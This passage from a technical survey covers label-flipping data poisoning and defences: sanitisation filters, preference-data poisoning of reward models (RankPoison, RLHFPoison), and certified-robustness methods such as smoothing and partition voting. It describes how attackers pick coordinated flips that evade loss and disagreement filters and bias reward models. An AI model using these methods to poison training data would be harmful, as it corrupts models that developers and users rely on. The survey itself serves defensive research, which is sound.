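| Moon | 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Reviews | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Reviews | 25% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
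| Reviews | 40% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

The kernel correction didn't beat the ordinary SVM in any of these rows, although the researchers matched its noise setting to the share of flipped labels. This fits the earlier finding that the correction helped against random flips but not against alfa. Nearest-neighbour relabelling did far worse here than in its own paper. On the reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it was 15 points worse than no defence, probably because wrong labels had formed local majorities and relabelling spread them.

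FLORAL gained nine points on Moon at 20% but less than one point on the reviews. The paper emphasises a larger gain over RoBERTa itself, which reached only 77.2% on the reviews at 40%. But an ordinary SVM on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so most of that gain came from the SVM rather than from the simulated flips.

FLORAL also corrects some labels by accident, since flipping a label that the attacker has already flipped restores it. The paper estimates that this corrects 25–35% of the poisoned labels, leaving most in place. FLORAL improved accuracy against alfa, alfa-tilt and the greedy attack, but the paper warns that it may work less well against other attacks.

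### Attackers who expect a filter

An attacker who knows or guesses how the filter works can choose flips that pass it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past many common filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and training loss. However, these attacks add new points instead of flipping labels.

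An attacker who can only flip labels can't move examples closer together but can choose ones that are already close. In the spam campaign, this takes no special effort, because the emails the spammer would flip to get the campaign through are already similar. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* leaves such coordinated flips to future work, along with attackers who try to avoid detection.

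*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that filters usually assume that poisoned points lie far from clean ones, an assumption that fails when an attacker groups the poisoned points together. Defenders have responded by changing the training, so they don't have to decide which labels are false. The paper's examples include combining the predictions of several models, adding random noise during training, and limiting the size of each gradient.

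### Disagreement without an attacker

Preference data make that decision harder, because honest people disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that judgements vary with culture, expertise, fatigue and the wording of the instructions, and that some comparisons have no single correct answer. For example, one user may want detail that another finds verbose, and a cautious answer may be right in a medical setting but irritating in casual conversation.

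Published estimates of wrong labels in preference data are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites studies that found 20–40% of pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. These figures don't measure how often two annotators agree about the same pair. To count wrong labels, a researcher first has to decide which labels are right, and may then count a minority opinion as an error.

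The agreement rate can be low even if nobody makes a mistake. If a share $p$ of honest annotators prefers answer A, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For an 80% preference this is 68%, and for a 60% preference it is 52%, barely better than chance.

A small number of flipped labels is hard to find among honest disagreements. Suppose that in a dataset of 30,000 pairs, 6,000 of the honest labels (20%) go against the majority view. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the attack that promoted a single answer flipped about 90 labels. Even a perfect detector of minority labels would flag 6,090 pairs, and only 1.5% of them would be flips. Wu and colleagues add that people checking the data by hand can't reliably identify the flips either, because an odd preference may be sincere.

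Nearest-neighbour relabelling would be especially harmful here. In the earlier dataset with ten types of comparison, the attacker had turned six types from 80–20 in favour of answer A to 49–51. If the defender treats all comparisons of one type as neighbours, relabelling makes those six types unanimous for B and the four untouched types unanimous for A. This keeps all six reversed majorities and erases the honest minority labels in all ten types.

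### Looking for high losses

A filter can instead use the reward model's loss. This approach assumes, as *Preference VLM* (2025) states, that networks learn general patterns before they start to fit wrong labels, so a wrong label has a high loss early in training.

Researchers often test such methods on random flips, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as the standard way to simulate label noise. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on robust RLHF and DPO mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data. Random flips are easier for a loss filter to catch because many of them reverse clear preferences.

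Suppose that the model has learned the honest preferences exactly. The logistic losses are then as follows:

| Label | Model's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip of a 95% preference | 5% | 3.00 |
| Honest minority label on an 80% preference | 20% | 1.61 |
| Flip of an even comparison | 50% | 0.69 |

A filter that removes the labels with the highest loss first will remove a flipped label on a clear preference, then an honest label that disagrees with the majority, and last a flipped label on an even comparison. RankPoison flips mostly near-even comparisons, so this filter would tend to remove honest minority labels before most of the attack's flips.

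*RLHFPoison* tried this filter against its own attack by discarding the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss.

| | Clean labels | RankPoison | RankPoison, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Test pairs where the safer answer gets the higher reward | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

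The filter removed about two fifths of the extra length, although it discarded as many pairs as the attacker had flipped. The share of harmful answers rose, even though the reward model's accuracy on safety returned to its clean level. The filter may have discarded some difficult but honest safety judgements, and chance variation between training runs could also explain part of the rise.

Giving suspicious labels less weight is less drastic than deleting them. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a confidence for each label and uses it as a weight. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number between 1 and 14. The answer marked as preferred began with the correct number but then added a long series of irrelevant problems and solutions. The method gave this label a confidence of 0.037.

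If labels flip at random at rate η, and the model gives a recorded label the probability $p$, Bayes' rule puts the chance that nobody flipped it at

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)}.$$

The weight is about 0.04 when η = 0.2 and $p$ = 0.01, close to the figure in the example. When $p$ = 0.5, it is 0.8, which equals $1-\eta$, so the model has added no information. Such a weight can help identify a glaring mistake, but it can't distinguish a flipped near-even comparison from an unflipped one.

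Detection has also worked poorly against other kinds of preference poisoning. *Best-of-Venom* found it ineffective against injected preference pairs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors against an attack on image generators that poisoned preference pairs without flipping labels. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, a detector based on the difference in reward caught 4.5% of the poisoned ones, slightly less than the 5% expected from flagging pairs at random.

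### Tests on targeted flips

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences against flips chosen to promote or demote particular answers. The spectral method looks for pairs with unusual features compared with the rest of the data. The loss method trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and retrains it. ALIBI randomises the labels to limit each one's influence, then applies Bayesian corrections. Meta-Sift, which is also meant to identify and remove poisoned data, needs too much repeated training to run on a language model.

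| Data | Spectral method | Loss method | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons (LLaMA-7B), 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on two robots out of three |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Most effective, but limited |
| Amazon reviews (neural network), 10% flipped | Not very effective | Not very effective | Cut promotion success from 100% to about 60%, and demotion to about 40% |

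The loss method removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, so it depended on the flip budget, which a real defender may not know. For the safety comparisons, that is about 135 of the 30,000 pairs. If thousands of honest minority labels have a high loss, those 135 may include hardly any flips.

In the earlier image experiments by Dey and Islam, flips were hard to find because the network had learned its features from the flipped labels. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the spectral method to text embeddings that don't depend on the labels, but the method still failed. They joined the embeddings of each pair's two answers, with the winning answer's first. A flip changes only the order of two ordinary answers, so the joined embedding needn't look unusual.

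ALIBI's failure on the safety comparisons is more surprising because the attack was so small. The repeated answers in this dataset probably explain it. They may leave few unflipped comparisons to contradict the flipped ones, and limiting each label's influence doesn't add any.

### Comparing several reward models

Another possible signal is disagreement between reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several models on different parts of the data, or from different random starts, and measures the standard deviation of the rewards they give to an answer. The paper uses large values to detect answers that are unlike the training data, not to find flipped labels.

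How well disagreement among models detects flipped labels should depend on how the flips are distributed. An isolated flip affects only the models trained on it, so the others may label that pair differently. But suppose an attacker flips 5% of the labels to favour long answers, and the defender splits the data evenly among four models. About 5% of each model's training labels are then flipped, so all four models learn the same bias and their disagreement doesn't reveal the flips.

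*Two Minds Better Than One* introduces harder training pairs gradually and has two reward models select pairs for each other, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. Selecting pairs this way should help with errors that only one model has fitted. A coordinated attack can mislead both models for the same reason it misleads four models.

### Several annotators for each pair

Wu and colleagues suggest preventing flipped labels instead, by giving each annotator a small part of the dataset, collecting many judgements of each pair, and recording the majority vote. They don't test this, but a short calculation shows where it would help.

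In this example, four of 70 annotators are dishonest, as in the earlier case, and every pair is assigned to annotators at random. With three annotators per pair, the dishonest ones decide a pair if at least two of them judge it, or if one does and the two honest annotators disagree. The table shows the share of pairs they decide.

| Honest preference | One annotator | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
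| 100% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Voting protects clear preferences very well. At 80% it provides no benefit by this measure, and for closer preferences the attackers decide more pairs than they would without voting, because the honest votes often cancel out. Voting also requires three times as many labels. An attacker who can edit the finished votes has an even easier task, since one flip can overturn any pair with a two-to-one vote.

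Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If each of three honest annotators has an 80% chance of preferring A, the majority will prefer A 90% of the time, which raises the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model from 1.39 to 2.15. Developers can avoid this by training on all the votes, but then they lose the protection that voting gives to clear preferences.

Repeated judgements are more useful for checking annotators than for checking labels. If 80% of honest annotators prefer the same answer in each pair, two honest annotators agree 68% of the time. To flip 5% of a dataset, the four annotators would have to reverse seven of every eight labels they gave, and their agreement with honest colleagues would fall to about 37%. A hundred shared pairs would be enough to detect that drop. But someone who promotes a single answer by reversing one label in 19 still agrees with honest colleagues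 66% of the time, and ordinary differences between people could hide a drop of two points.

Of these signals, an annotator's record suits preference data best, because it comes from comparing people who judged the same pair and doesn't require a correct answer. It works against broad attacks by a few annotators, but not if the maker of the training software changes labels after honest people have given them.

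### The cost to minority opinions

Removing false labels normally improves a spam dataset, but removing unusual preferences can delete something the reward model was supposed to learn. If a filter deletes every minority label from comparisons where opinion is split 80–20, the remaining labels are unanimous, and training pushes the two rewards as far apart as it can, as the noise-corrected loss did in the untouched types.

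*SAFER* (2025) warns that filters based on aggregate statistics may overlook subtle but valuable annotations. Its alternative is to examine individual features inside the reward model, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A developer can then look for labels that are questionable with respect to safety in particular. *Preference VLM* sends uncertain comparisons to people for a new judgement, which costs more than deleting them but adds information. (The Trim-K method of Yang and colleagues removes the pairs whose flips could do the most harm, without trying to identify which labels are false.)

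Filtering by annotator can harm a minority even more. Suppose most annotators prefer detailed answers and a few honestly prefer short ones. Where opinion is split 80–20, an annotator from the smaller group might take the minority view in 60% of pairs. That person would agree with a typical colleague on only 44% of those pairs, which is much closer to the attackers' 37% than to the usual 68%. A developer who removes annotators with low agreement would delete all of this person's labels, including the 40% that match the majority view.

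## What can be guaranteed for a classifier when the number of flips is bounded?

A certificate for a classifier proves that a prediction would stay the same after any set of up to $r$ label flips. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas a filter that has stopped every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certification methods differ mainly in how large an $r$ they can prove.

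### Average error and single predictions

The learning-theory limits, such as an error of 2η under nasty noise, concern the average error. Suppose a spam filter is proven to have an error rate below 2%. It may still misjudge almost 200 out of 10,000 emails, and the proof doesn't let anyone tell which ones. An attacker who wants a particular email to get through can succeed without violating the guarantee. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, give loans and parole as examples where such a guarantee is often unacceptable, because each person cares about one decision. They describe their method as the first to certify single predictions against any kind of data poisoning.

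Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that average guarantees of this kind also assume that the test examples come from the same distribution as the clean training data. A certificate for a single prediction doesn't need this assumption.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the prediction is correct. A filter that classifies every email as spam is immune to any number of flips. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and provably still gets right after $r$ flips. If half the test emails are spam, this filter has a certified accuracy of 50% at every $r$.

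The defender computes the certificate from labels that may already contain flips. The certificate still holds, because undoing $r$ flips also takes $r$ flips. If no set of $r$ or fewer flips can change the prediction, and the attacker made at most $r$, then restoring the clean labels wouldn't change it either.

### A vote over random flips

Randomized smoothing, the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, adds random flips to the training labels. It can be pictured as making many copies of the labels, flipping each label in each copy with probability $q$, training a classifier on every copy and taking the majority prediction. Let $p$ be the share of classifiers that make this prediction. The random flips partly hide any change an attacker makes to the original labels.

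Take one label that the attacker flips. Before the attack, a random copy contains the original value with probability $1-q$ and the opposite value with probability $q$. After the attack, these two probabilities change places. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two situations is

$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} + q\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The random flips are independent, so the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each label. Labels that the attacker does not flip contribute zero, so with $r$ flips the total is $r$ times the divergence for one flipped label.

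Training a classifier and making a prediction can't increase the divergence, because they only process the labels. The vote can therefore change by no more than this total. To overturn the result, the attacker has to lower the winner's share from $p$ to one half, and the divergence of an even vote from the original one is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

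As long as the total stays below this figure, the winner keeps its majority. Solving for the number of flips gives the certificate:

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

For a vote share of $p = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 0.92 at $q = 0.1$, 4.8 at $q = 0.3$ and 19.9 at $q = 0.4$, so the formula certifies 0, 4 and 19 flips respectively.

The zero at $q = 0.1$ comes from a loose formula. One flip can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $(1-q)/q$, which is 9, so a losing share of 1% can grow to at most 9%. The prediction is safe against one flip even though the formula doesn't show it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an exact calculation of how far the vote can move, which certifies about twice as many flips but can require a lot of computation beforehand.

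### Why more random flips don't simply help

These figures are for a fixed vote share, but a larger $q$ usually lowers that share because the copies contain more wrong labels and disagree more often. For example, a classifier might predict the most common label among the 15 training emails nearest to a new one, all of which are marked as spam. A copy then votes "legitimate" only if at least eight of those labels flip.

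| Random flip rate $q$ | Vote share $p$ | Flips certified by the formula | Flips certified by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 79% | 2 | 3 |

Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.4 greatly reduces the effect of each flip the attacker makes, but it also lowers the vote share, which cancels the gain. This prediction actually withstands any seven flips, and an attacker would need eight to change it. Both calculations give a number below seven because they use only the vote share, so their guarantees must hold for any classifier that could have produced it, including one that depends heavily on a few labels.

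### Least squares instead of sampling

Training thousands of classifiers for every certificate would be slow and still wouldn't provide enough samples. With $q = 0.0001$, a rate that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing share is below about $10^{-184}$, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

They avoid sampling by using a least-squares classifier. With labels of 0 and 1, its score for a new example is

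$$\sum_i a_i y_i,$$

and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights $a_i$ depend on the features of the training examples and the new example, but not on the labels. Flipping a label at random changes one term of the sum and leaves the others alone, so nobody has to retrain anything.

The score of a random copy is therefore a sum of independent terms. The Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for such sums, bounds the chance that it lands on the wrong side:

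$$P\Big(\sum_i a_i y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \;\le\; \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t a_i y_i}\big].$$

Because $t$ is a single number, a computer can find its best value quickly. That value gives a guaranteed limit on the losing share, and putting this limit into the formula gives a deterministic certificate. When $q$ is very small, the calculation needs high-precision arithmetic, and below $q = 0.0001$ it soon required too much computation.

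The features must not depend on the labels either, or an attacker could change the $a_i$. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their features from networks trained on other classes, or learned them without labels. But their formula for the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the classifier's weights small, uses the training labels. Strictly, the proof needs a strength that the attacker's flips can't affect.

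### What smoothing certified

The Dogfish dataset has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Attacks of at most 23 flips each, or 1.3% of the labels, left fewer than 1% of an undefended classifier's test predictions intact. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. In both cases, the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test image.

At the $q$ of 0.0001 used here, an average copy of the 1,800 labels contains 0.18 random flips, and about 84% of copies contain none. Those copies all vote for the prediction of the ordinary least-squares classifier, so the majority never differs from it. The random flips are needed only for the proof. This classifier is more robust than the undefended one, a logistic regression on a network's features, and the difference must come from the least-squares fit, its regularisation or its features.

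On MNIST 1/7, a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Part of this loss may come from the features, which a network had learned from the other eight digits. CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of two, was harder, and certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips (0.35% of the labels).

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier, and the number of flips the attack needed tracked the certified number reasonably well. A large gap would have meant a weak attack or a loose certificate.

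### One vote for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi limit the attacker's influence by having several models vote. For label flips, their method sorts the training examples by their content alone, for instance by pixel values, and divides them into $k$ parts. It trains one model on the labels of each part and returns the class with the most votes. Since the sorting ignores the labels, a flip can't move an example to another part, so it can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

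Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Each changed vote moves from the winner to the loser and narrows the gap of 400 by two, so 200 flips can tie the vote at 500 each. The prediction is therefore certain to survive 199 flips, or 200 if ties go to the original winner. In general, the certified number of flips is half the vote gap between the top two classes, rounded down after an adjustment for ties.

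The models can be deep networks, but their training has to be deterministic. Otherwise, a model could change its vote even if none of the labels in its part of the data were flipped. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seeds and the order of the examples. Their models share features learned from all the images without labels, so each model needs only a few labels to learn the classes.

The table gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. MNIST here means all ten digits.

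| Data | Parts | Labels per part | Flips certified | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, voting guarantees a prediction against up to 392 flips, more than twice the 175 for smoothing. Voting loses surprisingly little accuracy even when the separate models are poor, but this depends on features learned without labels. Levine and Feizi also tested a version of the method that covers added and deleted examples, in which each model learns everything from its own part of the data. Accuracy with 1,000 parts then fell to 44.5%.

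A certificate of this kind cannot exceed half the number of parts. With 50 parts, the median certificate is already 25, the maximum, so only more parts could raise it. If each part has $m$ labels, the limit is a fraction $1/(2m)$ of the dataset. To certify any prediction against an attacker who flips 5% of the labels, each model must therefore learn from at most ten labels. For an attacker who flips 20%, the rate in many of the support vector machine experiments, the maximum is two labels per model.

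On MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi used a specialised version of the method and certified every correct prediction, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Certifying against that many flips requires splitting the data into parts with about one label each. One label per part is presumably enough for this task because the 1s and 7s already form separate groups in the unlabelled data, so labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

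Bagging, a related method, instead trains each model on a random subset of the data, and the subsets can overlap. The resulting guarantees are probabilistic, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

### Exact answers for very wide networks

Smoothing and voting both give lower bounds on the number of flips a prediction can survive, so a prediction certified against 20 flips may survive 50. An exact certificate gives the true number, but it has to account for everything training does with the flipped labels, and nobody knows how to do that for most neural networks.

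Very wide networks are an exception. As a network's layers get wider, its training behaves more like that of a kernel method. This kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly a small change in the network's parameters would affect its outputs for two inputs. If the network trains with a hinge loss and a suitable penalty on its last layer, then in the limit of infinite width it becomes a support vector machine with this kernel and no intercept.

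Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this to derive what they call the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. Their method, LabelCert, applies the solver-based exact method for SVMs mentioned earlier to this kernel. To make the training equations manageable for the solver, they rewrite the products in them as linear constraints, some on variables that can only be 0 or 1.

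They applied it mainly to graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network using the links between them. In the Karate Club network, a small social network that researchers often use as an example, flipping a single label could lower one such classifier's accuracy by 50%.

LabelCert can also certify a whole test set at once. Suppose three predictions each depend on a different label, and the attacker can flip only one label. Any of the predictions could be overturned, so checking them separately certifies none. But one flip can overturn only one of them, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least two will hold. This fits real attacks better, since developers usually train a model once and then use it for every prediction. With collective certificates, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that the worst possible damage often stops growing over a range of medium-sized budgets,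 a plateau that earlier attacks had not revealed.

The solver is the bottleneck, because in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoided the need for a solver by making the error penalty $C$ small enough that sorting the labels by their contributions gives the exact number, as in the earlier example with six contributions. On CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the data kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while a vote among models trained on 1,000 separate parts of the data can't certify anything beyond 500 flips.

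The same approach works for kernel regression (the kernel version of least squares) with any settings, because the score is always a weighted sum of the labels. It would therefore also give an exact answer for the least-squares classifier on Dogfish, without random flips or tiny probabilities.

Real networks have a finite width, so the certificate is not exact for them, although their outputs get closer to those of the kernel method as the width grows. Another method applies to ordinary networks by tracking upper and lower limits on every parameter throughout training. However, these limits widen at every step, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that they can become useless after a few steps. On CIFAR-10, their certificate was much stronger than the one from parameter limits, although the models compared were not identical, only similar.

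### Fewer parts and stronger votes

Changing a model's vote often takes more than one flip, but partition voting assumes that one is enough. Suppose that ten models vote 8 to 2, ties go to the original winner, and changing any of the eight winning votes takes 20 flips. An attacker has to change four votes to change the prediction. Ordinary vote counting therefore certifies the prediction against three flips, but changing four votes takes 80, so the prediction is safe against 79.

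EnsembleCert, also by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, does this calculation with a separate certificate for each model. The models usually differ in how many flips they can withstand, so it searches for the combination of votes that would change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips. This resembles the knapsack problem, and a standard algorithm solves it efficiently.

With strongly regularised kernel regression, splitting the data into more parts weakened the guarantee, because each model had fewer labels and became easier to change. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate fell from 219 flips with ten parts to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, using more parts strengthened the guarantee.

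These comparisons show how the number of parts affects one kind of model, so they don't show that ten parts are best overall. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models reached 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with simple vote counting. The new medians are also slightly more generous because they cover only correctly classified examples. The 2026 method's clearest advantage is that it can certify large budgets for some predictions while training far fewer models.

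### When there are too few labels to divide

Graph datasets often have so few labels that dividing them among separate models makes the models much less accurate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cora-ML, which has seven classes. Dividing its labels into 80 parts reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 parts, each model would have had four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes.

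The remedy is to let each part generate extra labels for itself. Each part first spreads its few labels along the links of the graph to neighbouring points, then trains a model on the result and adds that model's most confident predictions as further labels. This restored accuracy on Cora-ML to around 80%. The guarantee still holds because no part uses another part's labels, so a flip can corrupt many of the generated labels in its own part but still changes only one vote. The method relies on linked points usually sharing a class, so it works less well on graphs where they don't.

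### What the guarantees cost

| Method | Conditions | Computing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with least squares | Linear model; features independent of the labels | Close to ordinary classification | 94.5% on MNIST 1/7, against 99.1% undefended |
| Partition voting | Deterministic training; a split that ignores the labels | One model per part; about 5.5 hours on one graphics processor for 1,000 parts of CIFAR-10, after learning the features | 89.0% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, 90.9% with 50 |
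| LabelCert | SVM or very wide network | Practical for a few hundred labels at most | No change to the model |
| Exact sorting | SVM with small $C$, kernel regression, or a matching very wide network | Fast for one SVM; seconds to minutes per prediction when combined with voting | Depends on how much accuracy a small $C$ costs |

The two 2026 papers share two authors but disagree about the last entry. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe accuracy with a small $C$ as competitive, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Gosch and colleagues list the loss of clean accuracy as a drawback of the method.

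The certified budgets are mostly small compared with the number of labels flipped in attacks. For CIFAR-10, even the median budget of 392 flips is only about 0.8% of the labels, while the four strongest SVM attacks flipped 20%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attacks tried to ruin a whole classifier with one set of flips, whereas the certificates protect each prediction against flips chosen for it alone. A defender who expects a few hundred bad labels among 50,000 can already use these guarantees, but one who expects several thousand will get them only on tasks where the classifier can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled data.

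## Do such guarantees extend to preference learning?

A reward model that picks the better of two answers is a binary classifier of feature differences, so partition voting and smoothing should be able to certify its choices. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have published a test of either method on a reward model.

To apply partition voting, a developer would train one reward model on each part of the preference data and have each model vote for one of the two answers. The split must not depend on the labels, but many datasets record a preference by listing the preferred answer first, so flipping a label reverses the order of the answers. A split based on the raw text could then move the flipped pair to another part and change two votes instead of one. Putting the two answers in alphabetical order before splitting avoids this.

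The least-squares classifier used for smoothing can also be used for preference learning, with features from a frozen language model. As before, sorting the labels' contributions would give the exact number of label flips a choice can withstand, without randomly flipping any labels.

The certificates shrink when honest annotators disagree. Suppose that each of 100 models learns from five labels that bear on a comparison and follows their majority. If annotators favour answer A 80% of the time, about 94 models vote for A, and the choice withstands 43 flipped labels. If they favour A 60% of the time, about 68 models vote for A, and the choice withstands only 17.

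Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each answer, which a certified choice between two answers doesn't provide. Majority votes may not produce a consistent ranking either. If one model ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The developer could instead certify that flips move each answer's reward by at most δ, for instance by taking the median reward over the models. But the odds between two answers in the final language model could still change by a factor of up to $e^{2\delta/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when δ and β are both 0.1.

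### Why generated text is harder to certify

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid the reward model by voting among whole language models. They train a separate model on each part of the data and let the models vote on every token. They assume an attacker can change the inputs, the labels or both, so the certificates cover flipped preferences.

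Each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer applies if an attacker can change any of the first nine. If each of the ten tokens stays the same under $r$ changes when the earlier tokens are fixed, the whole sequence does too. The sequence is therefore only as secure as its least secure token, and tokens are less secure at the many points in ordinary prose where two words would do equally well.

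Most such changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker can't produce an output from a specified harmful set. Suppose 20 models give four possible next tokens 11, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and give a harmful token none. An attacker can make the runner-up win by moving four votes to it from the winner, but has to move six to make the harmful token win. The choice is therefore stable against three changes and valid against five.

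In experiments on preference-based alignment, Ghitu and Wicker certified stability over eight tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, received much stronger certificates than DPO. A certificate is only a lower bound on robustness, so this doesn't prove DPO is easier to attack. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, dividing the data and voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

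The method takes a lot of computation to run, since all the models must vote on every token. Validity also requires a list of forbidden outputs. That works for an agent that must not send money to the wrong account, but not against an attack like RankPoison, which makes answers longer without needing any particular phrase.

### Ruling out a named target

Yang and colleagues' attack paper gives a different kind of guarantee by proving lower bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs to bring log-linear DPO to specified parameters $\theta^*$. Each flip adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the gradient, and the vectors from the chosen flips must sum to a required shift $g$.

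The simplest bound uses only the vectors' lengths. If answer features have length at most 1, a feature difference has length at most 2 and a flip vector at most $2\beta$. By the triangle inequality, $K$ flips can't produce a shift longer than $2\beta K$, so the attacker needs

$$K \ge \frac{\|g\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta},$$

where ε is how far the sum may miss. With β = 0.1, a required shift of length 5 and no tolerance, that is at least 25 flips.

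Twenty-five flips would be enough only if all their vectors had the maximum length and pointed the same way. The coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two vectors, limits how closely they can align. Let $B$ be the length of the longest vector. Squaring the length of the sum gives $K$ terms of at most $B^2$ each and $K(K-1)$ cross terms of at most $\mu B^2$ each:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in F} v_i\Big\|^2 \le B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

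An attack with $K$ or fewer flips is impossible if the right-hand side is below $(\|g\|-\varepsilon)^2$. In the same example, with $B = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 24.2 for $K = 53$, below the required 25, and 25.1 for $K = 54$, so the bound rules out any attack with 53 or fewer flips.

This improvement depends heavily on the coherence:

| Coherence | Largest number of flips ruled out |
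|---|---|
| 0 | 624 |
| 0.2 | 53 |
| 0.26 | 47 |
| 0.81 | 27 |
| 1 | 24 |

The values 0.26 and 0.81 come from the two sets of Reddit comparisons in the earlier attack experiments. The set with 0.26 was selected for low overlap. For the randomly selected pairs, the coherence bound rules out only three more flips than the length bound. The coherence bound can be weak because μ is a maximum, so two nearly identical pairs anywhere in the dataset push μ close to 1.

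A third bound replaces coherence with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix of flip vectors can lengthen any vector. This bound accounts for all the pairs, but it weakens when many of their flip vectors point in the same direction. If the dataset in the example had 1,000 identical flip vectors of length 0.2, the spectral bound wouldn't rule out even a single flip.

The required shift is a sum over the whole dataset, so it usually grows with the number of pairs. If it averages 0.02 per pair and β = 0.1, then by the length bound the attacker has to flip at least 10% of the labels, however large the dataset is.

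Each bound covers only one target set of parameters, but an attacker who wants longer answers can accept any parameters that produce them. In the earlier length example, exactly reversing the model's weight took 72 flips, but making it negative took only 37. To rule out a behaviour, a defender would need a bound that holds for every set of parameters that produces it, which Yang and colleagues don't provide. The required shift also has to be calculated from clean labels, so the bounds can show how exposed a trusted dataset would be, but they can't show that an untrusted one is clean.

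### Trimming the most influential pairs

In their October 2026 defence paper, Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that the defender knows the target. Trim-K gives each pair the score

$$s_i = \beta\|d_i\|,$$

the length of the gradient shift that flipping it would cause. A flip reverses $d_i$ but doesn't change its length, so the attacker can't alter the scores. The defender sets $K$ to an upper limit on the number of flips, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The method assumes that a flip among the remaining pairs will do less harm.

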